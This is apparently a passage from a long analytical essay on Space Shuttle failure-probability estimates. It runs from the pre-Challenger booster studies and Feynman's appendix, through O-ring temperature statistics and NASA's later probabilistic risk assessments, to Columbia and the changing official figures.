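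In 1983 Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier reviewed this work in a study that Teledyne Energy Systems produced for the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. They wrote that Wiggins had presented the launch data and then disregarded it, with an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". They reanalysed the records of Navy, Air Force and NASA missile programmes and concluded that about one booster in 100 failed.

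Reports of their figure differ. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, citing the *Boston Globe*, gives one booster failure in every 35 shuttle launches. Each launch used two boosters, so one failure per 100 boosters would be one in 50 launches, which explains only part of the difference. Representative Edward Markey, who wrote to NASA about the study after the accident, thought it meant that a disaster had been virtually certain. But even at one in 35, the chance of at least one loss in 25 launches was about 52%.

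The nuclear safety panel had studied the boosters repeatedly since at least 1983 and settled on a failure rate of one in 1,000. It based this figure on the work of three professional risk analysts, who had used the failure rates of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. At the rates Wiggins reported, that many launches would have included between 32 and 56 failures, compared with only about two at the panel's rate. Unless the launches in its records failed much less often than Wiggins's rates imply, the panel had already allowed generously for improvements in the technology.

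| Source of the estimate | Booster failure rate | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, record of other solid rockets | 1 in 34 to 1 in 59 launches | Counted failures |
| Wiggins, values used for the shuttle | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per booster | Its overseers' judgement |
| Teledyne, 1983 | About 1 in 100 | Reanalysis of launch records |
| Nuclear safety panel | 1 in 1,000 | Launch records, probably adjusted by judgement |
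| Johnson Space Center, 1985 | 1 in 100,000 | Judgement, through a table of categories |

Although the Air Force had paid for the Teledyne study and the panel included a Defense Department member, Colonel John Joyce, the panel did not adopt the study's figure either. It disagreed with NASA, which wanted a lower number. Joyce told the House hearing that the panel had raised the difference with NASA several times and "couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach one in 100,000. The panel and NASA had still not agreed when Challenger flew.

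NASA argued that the risk analysts had ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins on crewed vehicles. That objection is partly fair, but the older rockets were still relevant. The shuttle's booster was based mainly on the Air Force's Titan III, which the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* calls one of the most reliable solid rockets ever produced. For NASA's figure to be right, the shuttle's boosters had to be about 1,700 times safer than the rockets with the lowest failure rate in the Wiggins data.

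### A goal that became an estimate

At the same hearing, five weeks after the accident, Silveira said that one in 1,000 was "probably a little pessimistic". He said the actual risk would be one in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". When asked how NASA had arrived at the number, he said it came from engineering judgement in reviewing the design, because NASA did not think it had a statistical database. None of the published accounts contains a calculation that produces one in 100,000, and Silveira's answer suggests that NASA never made one.

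NASA's figure may have begun as a safety target that people came to treat as an estimate. In 1969 a NASA task group wrote that the shuttle should be as safe as a commercial jet, and in the early 1970s the programme depended on convincing a sceptical White House and Congress that it would be cheap and routine. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, told IEEE Spectrum that some people there "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed risk by what they thought was acceptable. But he was describing the general attitude at NASA and did not say who chose one in 100,000.

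NASA officials also used the figure for different things. In the 1985 document it was the chance that a booster casing or joint would fracture, and in the *Globe*'s account it was the chance that an accident would breach the plutonium's container. One manager first wrote that he could not quantify the chance of an engine failure, then gave Feynman this figure for it. According to the Air Force's range safety officer, senior NASA people had also used it for the whole shuttle when they argued against fitting explosive charges to destroy a shuttle that went off course. The famous version, one lost shuttle in 100,000 flights, is the broadest of these claims and the least supported.

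Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA required analysts doing early shuttle risk studies to treat its experts' opinions as data, including a booster failure rate of one in 100,000 that had no formal analysis behind it. Those studies estimated the risk at about one loss in several thousand flights.

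## What did the engineers and Feynman estimate, and from what evidence?

Challenger took off on the cold morning of 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between two segments of one of its solid rocket boosters and burned a hole in the main engines' hydrogen tank. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, should have sealed the joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching because cold makes rubber stiff.

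A few days later William Graham, NASA's acting head, asked his former teacher Richard Feynman to join the presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Feynman recalled in his 1987 talk that he learned little from public briefings and wanted to question technical staff directly. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, he heard Louis Ullian, the range safety officer who had wanted explosive charges on the shuttle, describe his argument with senior NASA people about the risk. Feynman wondered whether managers and engineers also disagreed about parts that had not failed, so he examined the main engines and flight computers as well as the boosters. His findings became Appendix F of the Rogers Commission's report. He had threatened to take his name off the main report if anyone changed the version of the appendix he had approved.

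### What each estimate measured

Feynman opened the appendix with two estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle, roughly one in 100 from engineers and one in 100,000 from managers. But nearly all his later numbers apply to only one part of the shuttle, and some apply to a single rocket.

Ullian had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about one in 25. Many of these failures happened in the first few flights of a new design, when engineers were still finding its mistakes. Feynman therefore thought one in 50 more reasonable for a mature solid rocket. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, the rate might fall below one in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the time could reach one in 1,000. He gave no separate count for mature rockets, so the step from one in 25 to one in 50 is his judgement. He also did not say what Ullian had counted as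 a failure, so the 121 may include rockets that failed their missions without exploding.

These rates are for one booster, and the shuttle had two, so Feynman doubled them. At one in 50 per booster, a booster would fail on about one flight in 25, and the chance of at least one failure in the shuttle's first 25 flights would be about 64%. At one in 100 per booster, that chance would be about 40%, so the accident was unsurprising at either rate.

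Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail, and added his own calculation.

| What the estimate covers | Who made it | Estimate | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rocket, including new designs | Ullian | 1 in 25 | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |
| One solid rocket of mature design | Feynman | 1 in 50 | Ullian's count, adjusted by judgement |
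| One solid rocket, with special care | Feynman | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Main engines, per flight | Outside consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 | None |
| Main engines, per flight | Marshall engineers | 1 in 300 | None |
| Main engines, per flight | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Main engines, per flight | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | None |
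| Main engines, undiscovered faults only | Feynman | At least 1 in 500 | Failures in 250,000 seconds of running |
| Whole shuttle | Feynman | Of the order of 1 in 100 | Overall judgement |

The engineers disagreed with each other as well as with the managers. The engineers' own estimates differed by a factor of 100 to 200, and Rocketdyne's was closer to the managers' than to the consultant's. The gap between Marshall's engineers and the managers they reported to was wider, at a factor of more than 300.

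In a later talk, Feynman described asking four people at Marshall, three engineers and a manager named Judson Lovingood, to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about one in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it and described the tests and experience behind NASA's confidence. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, "minus epsilon", a mathematical term for a tiny amount, and then gave epsilon as one in 100,000.

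The poll is weak evidence. Three people who work together on the same engine are likely to share assumptions, and they were answering a few weeks after an accident that would have made anyone more pessimistic. Feynman's two accounts also give different figures for the engineers' estimate, one in 300 in the appendix and about one in 200 in the talk, but this difference hardly matters when management's figure was one in 100,000. Ullian's count is better evidence because it does not depend on how pessimistic anyone felt.

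Feynman wrote that the shuttle's chance of failure was "of the order of a percent" and that it was difficult to be more accurate. His figures for the parts imply roughly the same chance. If the boosters fail on between one flight in 50 and one in 500, and undiscovered engine faults add one in 500, the total is between about one in 45 and one in 250. That total excludes known engine faults, as well as the orbiter and the external fuel tank, which he did not study.

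### Sixteen engine failures

Feynman's is the only engine estimate given with its calculation. The main engines had run for a total of about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so the total equals 500 missions by a single engine. The shuttle's 25 flights account for about 15% of that time, so most of the running was on test stands.

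Sixteen serious failures in 500 engine-missions is a rate of about one in 31. Feynman did not use that rate, because 13 of the failures happened in the first 125,000 seconds of operation and only three in the next 125,000. Engineers had found and fixed many of the early faults. Purdue University's copy of the appendix includes Feynman's list of 13 kinds of engine problem, eight of which he marked as probably solved. Those still open included cracked turbine blades, worn bearings and a vibration that made some engines unusable.

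Nobody could be sure that the engineers had found every fault, so Feynman guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds of engine operation. That is 500 engine-missions, so one surprise would mean a one in 500 chance of failure for each engine on each mission. The chance that at least one of the three engines failed would be about three in 500, but he did not use this higher figure because the shuttle might contain some failures and could abort a flight on two engines. He concluded that undiscovered faults alone gave the engines at least a one in 500 chance of causing a mission to fail, and that the known, unsolved faults added to that risk.

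Feynman's guess of one surprise is near the optimistic end of what the record supports. If failures had continued at the rate of the second 125,000 seconds, when there were three, the engines would have had about six more in the next 250,000. Three is a small number to extrapolate from, so the range allowing for chance is wide, from about one to 17. If failures had instead kept falling as steeply as they had from 13 in the first 125,000 seconds to three in the second, the expected number would be slightly below one.

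The weaker step is inferring a failed mission from a serious engine failure, because an engine that fails on a test stand might have shut down safely in flight. If only one serious failure in ten would destroy a shuttle, the risk from undiscovered faults would be about one in 1,700 per flight, which is still 60 times the managers' figure of one in 100,000. For the managers to be right, only one serious failure in 600 could be fatal. Rocketdyne's estimate of one in 10,000 requires one in 60, which is optimistic but not absurd. The engine record was therefore strong evidence against the managers' estimate but much weaker evidence against Rocketdyne's.

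Feynman also expected surprises because the shuttle's engine was designed and assembled all at once. Aircraft engine makers usually test materials first, then parts such as bearings, and only then a whole engine. The shuttle engine's faults therefore appeared late and were expensive to trace. The engine was designed to last 55 missions, but workers had to replace its high-pressure fuel pump after every three or four missions' worth of running.

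### Erosion as evidence of safety

According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the boosters' O-rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one of them. On later flights they found more erosion, and also "blow-by", where gas got past a ring. The shuttle came home safely each time, and officials took this as evidence that the next flight would too.

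Feynman compared relying on earlier successful flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so erosion meant that the joint was behaving in a way the designers did not understand, and the damage could be worse on the next flight. Reactor analysts would call the erosion a precursor, but NASA treated it as a test that the joint had passed.

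Safe returns are some evidence, but the 24 before Challenger revealed little about a risk of one in 100. Damage to the booster seals was more informative. Engineers had packed the booster joints with putty to keep hot gas away from the rubber rings that sealed them. After assembling a booster, workers pumped air between the two rings in a joint to check for leaks. By 1984, engineers at Thiokol and Marshall suspected that this air was blowing holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. In the Commission's table of flights, inspectors found erosion, blow-by or heating at a booster seal on two of the first eight flights whose boosters they could examine. After NASA raised the test pressure, they found it on 12 of the next 15. These counts include the joints at the nozzle as well as those between segments, such as the one that failed on Challenger.

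Project managers at Marshall believed there was ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings as long as workers did the leak check at 200 pounds per square inch, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. The engineers suspected that this higher pressure was causing the erosion.

### The "safety factor of three"

In January 1985, gas burned a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring. Thiokol had cut pieces out of rings in a laboratory and found that a ring still sealed until the cut was about as deep as the ring's radius. Officials deciding whether Challenger could fly therefore claimed a safety factor of three.

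Engineers use "safety factor" differently. A bridge with a safety factor of three carries its expected load without damage and can stand up under three times that load. The extra strength allows for heavier traffic than expected or flaws in the steel. Feynman argued that if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The shuttle's designers had allowed for no erosion of the O-rings.

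The factor of three also holds only if the next flight does no more damage than the last. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inch removed would still seal. The Commission reports that NASA continued to fly on the basis of this difference. The tested depth is only about 1.06 times the calculated worst case. In another test, rings sealed with 0.125 inch cut away, which raises the ratio to about 1.4. Both ratios are well below three.

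The calculation was uncertain. The model assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber, an exponent the analysts had fitted to data for a similar material. Some data points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half. If the model predicted erosion through a third of the radius, this scatter alone made two-thirds plausible. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable because it depended on the holes in the putty, and blow-by had shown that a ring could leak without burning through. Feynman did not object to making such a model, only to "believing the answer". The Lewis Committee had found the same mistake in WASH-1400's control-rod calculation, which gave a single number that did not reflect the uncertainty in the model.

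### How the limit for turbine blades moved

Feynman wanted to know whether standards had slipped only on the boosters, and he found an answer in the turbine blades of the engines' high-pressure fuel pumps. NASA's original rule for certifying engines seems to have come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft engines. Two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the operating time that NASA wanted to certify. Engineers replaced so many parts between runs that a "whole engine" soon meant little, so NASA applied the rule to components instead.

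Then the blades began to crack, which the FAA counts as a failure. NASA measured running time in seconds at full power. Because blades were thought to last about twice as long at the slightly lower power of Challenger's flight, NASA counted each second at that power as half a second. On that scale the earliest known crack appeared at 1,375 seconds, and NASA made that the limit for all such blades.

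When someone objected that this abandoned the factor of two, defenders of the rule replied that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that is 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 looked cautious. Feynman found three mistakes in this reasoning. Two other turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. The new rule let blades run for as long as the sample that cracked, instead of half as long. Finally, inspectors saw the crack at 1,375 seconds, but it could have formed at any time after 1,100 seconds, when they had last found the blades intact, and later tests produced cracks at 1,150.

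A strict version of the original rule would have allowed 550 seconds, half of 1,100, or about two missions at Challenger's power level. The limit of 1,375 seconds allowed about five and a half missions. Feynman noted that one of Challenger's engines would have been very close to the limit by the end of the flight.

Finally, NASA changed the definition of failure to count only a blade that had broken completely, so no engine had failed. It reasoned that inspectors would look for cracks between flights, and that a blade without one would last through the next mission. Feynman admitted that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken off. Engineers had also changed the blades' shape and surface, and the new ones had not cracked so far. But he objected that nobody knew how fast cracks grew, so nobody could say how much safety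 remained.

Feynman found no such slippage in the work on the shuttle's computers. Programmers checked each piece of the shuttle's 250,000 lines of code, and a separate team then tested the finished software as a hostile customer would. The testers treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and had found only about six. This is good evidence that NASA could hold to a standard, though Feynman added that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests.

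### Did managers override a risk they knew about?

Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they did not talk to their engineers. In his talk he leaned towards a mixture of the two, suggesting that senior people had promised Congress a cheap shuttle that would fly often and then preferred not to hear about problems. He called this only a theory and said that many people had told him it was wrong.

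The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for about a decade, including some 9,000 pages of interviews, and published a book on the launch decision in 1996. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she first looked for misconduct, chose three apparent rule violations to study, and found that NASA's rules allowed all three. She concluded that the accident came from a mistake, not from managers knowingly taking a chance.

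Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Inspectors would find unexpected damage and treat it as a possible danger. Engineers would analyse it, conclude that the joint could tolerate it, and record it as an acceptable risk. They would then take the next safe flight as confirmation of their analysis and as a precedent for accepting slightly more damage. In the Times Higher Education, Vaughan described how behaviour that outsiders see as deviant can come to seem normal to people inside an organisation.

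Vaughan's best evidence is that managers and engineers accepted the O-ring erosion together. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had written the earlier analyses that accepted it. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, told the Commission that tests of the backup ring had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. Feynman was shocked to find the phrase "acceptable risk" in the booster documents, but Vaughan also found it in documents for other parts of the shuttle. A NASA procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable.

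She also thought hindsight had shaped the Commission's evidence. Fifteen working engineers took part in the telephone conference on the eve of the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching that night, though he had heard that some later said they would have supported the decision. Those engineers may have kept quiet during the conference.

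Later events at NASA also support Vaughan. The managers responsible for the decision moved to other jobs or retired early, yet engineers and managers kept accepting damage from insulating foam until such damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that replacing individuals had left the causes in place. She worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

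Other evidence suggests that some people did recognise the danger. Vaughan complains that the Commission misrepresented a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, who had called making "no change" to the joint unacceptable, rather than the joint itself. She is right about the memo, though the Commission's own account of it includes the words "no change". But Ray also drafted a 1979 memo that called Thiokol's defence of the joint's design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan also reads Boisjoly's 1985 warning of "catastrophe" as just the official name of a failure category, but that does not fit the letters Feynman mentions, in which engineers wrote "HELP!" and "RED ALERT".

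The telephone conference is the strongest evidence against the managers. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to tell the officials above him about the dispute. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, so even it did not conclude that NASA's most senior managers knowingly overrode a warning.

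Lovingood, the manager who gave Feynman an estimate of one in 100,000 for the chance of engine failure, took Thiokol to be recommending a delay on the eve of the launch. He suggested passing its concern up to higher officials, but Reinartz did not tell them. Lovingood's actions are a reason not to sort the people involved into careful engineers and reckless managers.

Vaughan's argument and Feynman's figures are also compatible, because engineers can judge a risk acceptable without judging it small. The Marshall engineers who put the chance of an engine failure at one in 200 kept working on flights. Vaughan shows that the booster engineers agreed to fly with eroded rings, but not how likely they thought a disaster was. Feynman's appendix gives no estimate by a Thiokol engineer of the chance that a joint would fail.

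On the eve of the launch, somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He replied that he had no data to do it with, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not.

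## What did the flight data show, before Challenger and over the whole programme?

Boisjoly said he had no data, but NASA and Thiokol had records of joint temperature and seal damage from earlier flights. Three statisticians later used those records to estimate the probability that the O-rings would fail on the morning of the launch.

### The flights missing from the chart

The telephone conference lasted about three hours. The forecast for launch time was 31°F, and the coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. The participants discussed a chart of the seven flights on which hot gas had damaged O-rings in the joints between booster segments. The coldest of these flights had three incidents of damage, the warmest, at about 75°F, had two, and the others had one each. Because the points formed a U, the participants found no evidence in past flights that temperature mattered.

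Cherry's University of Waterloo teaching handout, *Challenger*, reprints this chart and the introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The chart leaves out every flight without damage because the people who drew it felt that those flights contributed no information about temperature. The Rogers Commission called this a mistake.

Inspectors had examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights, so the chart omitted 16 of them. All 16 had launched with joints at about 66°F or warmer. All four flights that launched with joints below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 35 in 8,855, or about one in 250.

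Cherry supposes that the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two. The seven points would then have looked like a downward slope, and the participants might have seen the trend even without the other 16 flights.

There was also a physical reason to expect trouble, because colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat. Thiokol warned of this in its final message to NASA, but recommended launching and described the temperature data as "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blowby". Some participants had wanted to wait until the joints were warmer than 53°F.

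### The probability at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of an event changes with some measurement. Each flight had six joints between booster segments, and each joint had a primary ring and a backup. If p is the probability that a primary ring suffers damage at a joint temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit, the curve that best fits the 23 flights is:

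ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 at any temperature. Each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.12. At 60°F the curve gives each of the six rings a 14% chance of damage, or slightly less than one damaged ring per flight on average. At 31°F the chance is 82%, or about five damaged rings.

For a damaged primary ring to destroy a shuttle, gas must get past it and then past the backup ring. The statisticians had to estimate the probabilities of those steps from far fewer cases. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. If the six joints failed independently, 13% for the flight means about 2.3% for each joint.

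Even the 2% estimate was twice the engineers' rough figure for the whole shuttle, and the 13% estimate was 13,000 times the managers' figure. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also calculated a probability distribution for the risk at 31°F to allow for uncertainty. Its median was at least 13% and its mean was at least 16%.

These numbers are weak because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any launch in the data. The 23 flights covered a range of only about 28 degrees, so the curve had to extend almost as far again with no data to support it. If the chance of damage stopped rising as the temperature fell below 53°F, the curve would fit the 23 flights exactly as well, but the expected number of damaged primary rings on Challenger would have been about 1.6 instead of five.

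Even without that assumption, the range is wide. A logistic curve fitted to whether each flight had any damage gives a chance of damage above 99.9% at 31°F, but the 95% interval starts at about 48%. The chance of a catastrophe is more uncertain because it also depends on the steps that follow damage.

This objection seriously undermines the 13% figure but gives little support for launching. Thiokol's engineers knew that rubber stiffens in the cold, so they had no reason to expect the damage to level off just below the temperature of the coldest flight. Deciding to wait did not require a precise probability, only the knowledge that damage increased as the joints got colder and that no shuttle had flown anywhere near 31°F.

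Another objection is that the statisticians had the benefit of hindsight. By 1989 everyone knew which joint had failed and why, and an analyst who searches the records of a lost vehicle will usually find a warning somewhere. Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most accident investigations, because participants in the pre-launch conference were already arguing about cold and these joints, and the statisticians used only data from before the accident. But it may have affected how they modelled the steps from a damaged ring to a lost shuttle, which nobody at the conference had worked out.

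The shuttle's near misses before Challenger were evidence too, alongside the temperature data. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan showing that these near misses could have indicated a much higher probability of failure than NASA's studies had given.

### One loss in 25 flights and two in 135

The flights also bear on the dispute between engineers and managers. If the risk of losing a shuttle is p on every flight, the probability that the first loss happens on flight 25 is the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss:

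(1 − p)²⁴ × p

If the chance of losing a shuttle was one in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the probability of 24 successful flights followed by a loss on the 25th was about 0.0079. At the managers' figure of one in 100,000, it was about 0.00001. Feynman noted that at this lower rate NASA could launch daily for 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle. The accident was therefore about 790 times more likely if the engineers' figure was right. Someone who had initially favoured the managers' figure by 100 to one should then have favoured the engineers' by about eight to one.

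NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, so the same comparison is possible for the whole programme.

| Assumed risk per flight | Chance that the first loss is on flight 25 | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 125 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 25 | 1 in 67 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 127 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in a million |

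The managers' figure fails both tests. NASA's early studies do almost as badly. They put the risk at one loss in several thousand flights, and even at one in 1,000 the chance of two or more losses would have been less than 1%.

However, the flights do not show that the engineers' figure was correct. A first loss on flight 25, as happened with Challenger, is about as likely if the risk per flight is one in 10 as if it is one in 100. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of one in 68, with a 95% interval from about one in 19 to one in 560. These calculations also assume that the risk was the same on every flight, which was clearly false for Challenger because it launched in unusual cold. NASA also changed the shuttle repeatedly over 30 years.

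### NASA starts to calculate

After the accident, a National Research Council committee audited how NASA judged critical items and hazards. Its report, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), quotes NASA's definition of risk as "the chance (qualitative) of loss" of people, equipment or property. The committee found that NASA's earlier estimates had relied almost entirely on judgement, even though the agency had test data and engineering analyses it could have used. It recommended using numbers to decide which critical items to fix first. In an appendix, it applied trend analysis and PRA to the O-rings as they were before Challenger, to show what NASA could do.

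Many people at NASA still resisted PRA. Will Willoughby, the former head of reliability and safety, told IEEE Spectrum that "statistics don't count for anything". Others argued that a full PRA would cost too much and that the money would be better spent on strengthening the shuttle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon reply that somebody would then have to decide which part to strengthen, and that a PRA could answer that question. NASA staff also distrusted probabilities that expressed degrees of belief, until it became clear that the shuttle would never fly often enough to provide better estimates.

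NASA began with two trial studies, one of the auxiliary power units, which drive the shuttle's hydraulic systems, and one of the equipment that keeps the main propulsion system under pressure. In both, a few critical items accounted for most of the risk, and the analysts found important accident paths that NASA's earlier methods had missed. They also found that parts NASA had rated below Criticality 1 could contribute up to 30% of the risk.

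The shuttle's power units showed that adding a backup does not always make a system safer. They run on hydrazine, which can leak and then catch fire or explode. A third unit protects against the failure of the other two, but it also adds another possible source of leaks, which an engineer who only counts backups will miss.

NASA then had to pay for an independent PRA before it could launch the plutonium-powered Galileo probe. The analysts studied only the ascent, and their median estimate was one failure in 78 flights. They still concluded that the plutonium posed a low risk to the public, so the pessimistic estimate did not stop the mission.

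In 1995 NASA funded its first attempt at a PRA of a whole mission, using much the same event-tree and fault-tree methods as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analysts estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at between one in 76 and one in 230. They ran short of resources, so they assumed that several components added negligible risk and left out some hazards from outside the shuttle, such as tiny meteoroids piercing parts other than the tiles.

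In 1996 NASA's Administrator asked for an analysis by the agency's own staff, who also began building software to keep it up to date. Paté-Cornell and Dillon found that an early version of the software treated accident sequences as independent even when they shared an event, and did not properly account for common-cause failures. The teams using it studied only items of Criticality 1 and 1R. Rasmussen's team had worked on all of these problems 25 years earlier.

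### Which tiles mattered most

Black tiles on the shuttle's underside protected its aluminium skin from the heat of re-entry. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls that NASA invited her in 1988 to study some of the shuttle's subsystems. She chose the tiles after the head of mission safety and several astronauts told her they were worried about them.

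Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck worked out how losing one tile could lead to the loss of the shuttle. A tile might come off because its glue was weak or debris hit it. Hot gas could then strip neighbouring tiles, burn through the skin and reach whatever was underneath. They divided the underside into zones according to how often debris struck, how likely the neighbouring tiles were to come off, how hot the surface became and how vital the equipment beneath it was. A tile that covered a fuel line and lay in the path of debris mattered much more than one over an empty space.

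The black tiles accounted for an estimated 10% of the shuttle's total risk. If the total was near one loss in 100 flights, tiles alone would cause about one loss in 1,000 flights. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk, so inspectors could put most of their effort into a small part of the surface.

Ranking the tiles is a better use of PRA than estimating a single total. By then only two tiles had come off in flight, one because of a weak bond and one after a debris strike, and neither loss had damaged the skin. Two cases are far too few for a reliable failure rate, so the figure of one in 1,000 could easily be wrong by a large factor. But the ranking depends mostly on where debris lands and what lies under the skin, which engineers knew much better than the failure rate.

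The debris that hit the second tile probably came from the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. Reducing the risk therefore meant stopping the foam from coming off as well as inspecting the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon pointed out in 2001 that different parts of NASA managed the two systems, the tank at Marshall and the tiles at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. An analysis of either system alone would have missed the connection between them.

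### The loss of Columbia

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Johnson (2012), in *JSC S&MA Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, a history by the Johnson Space Center's safety office, attributes the loss to debris that struck the heat shield during launch. The debris was foam from the external tank. Launch film showed the strike, and engineers asked for photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but mission managers did not order them.

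The foam that destroyed Columbia punctured the leading edge of a wing, letting in hot gas, rather than knocking off a tile (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*). Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite material, covered the leading edge because it became too hot for tiles. A hole in a panel lets gas straight into the wing, whereas the skin under a missing tile may not burn through.

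The tile study therefore did not predict the accident, though people sometimes say it did. Its zones and percentages covered only the black tiles on the underside. It did identify falling foam as a threat to the heat shield more than a decade before foam destroyed a shuttle, and that warning applied to the panels too.

The foam also became more dangerous in 1998, when a federal environmental rule led NASA to stop using Freon to apply it. Years later, Benjamin and colleagues reported that debris strikes on the shuttle had increased significantly after the change, and estimated that the total risk of losing a crew had risen by about 80%. In 1998, however, NASA's limited PRA gave its lowest estimate of the risk since Challenger, one loss in 234 flights.

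NASA's stated risk when it lost Columbia was one in 145 per mission, according to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*. The following year Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager quoted in *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*, gave the record as two losses in 113 flights, or one in 57. That record alone does not show that NASA's figure was wrong, because at one in 145 the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights after Challenger was about 46%. The stronger evidence against the official figure came when analysts re-examined how well the leading-edge panels could withstand impacts and found them much weaker than they had assumed.

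### How the official estimates moved

The New York Times (2005) listed NASA's changing risk estimates two and a half years after the Columbia accident, as the agency prepared to fly again. Officials put the risk at one in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then lowered the estimate in stages over the next ten years, before more realistic studies raised it again.

The PRA that followed was far more thorough. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues report in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers had contributed to it. The 2006 version gave a mean risk of one in 67. By 2009 NASA had reduced the loss of foam, crews could inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit or wait for a rescue flight, and the mean had fallen to one in 85. The largest danger was now a strike by a meteoroid or a piece of space junk, at one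 in 277.

| Year | What the estimate covered | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A fracture in a booster; managers applied it to the whole shuttle | 1 in 100,000 | Feynman |
| 1988 | Officials' overall figure when flights resumed | 1 in 50 | The New York Times |
| About 1989 | Ascent only, for the Galileo launch | 1 in 78 (median) | Paté-Cornell and Dillon |
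| 1995 | Whole mission, with some parts and hazards left out | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | Paté-Cornell and Dillon |
| 1998 | Limited PRA | 1 in 234 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| Early 2000s | Revised assessments | 1 in 123 | The New York Times |
| 2006 | Whole mission, without docking | 1 in 67 (1 in 45 to 1 in 100) | Hamlin and colleagues |
| 2009 | Whole mission, with docking, repair and rescue | 1 in 85 (1 in 59 to 1 in 123) | Hamlin and colleagues |

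Published accounts differ slightly, and The New York Times gives one in 254 for 1998. The rows also cover different hazards, so the table does not show how the shuttle's actual risk changed. The estimates may have improved up to 1998 partly because the analysts left out some hazards.

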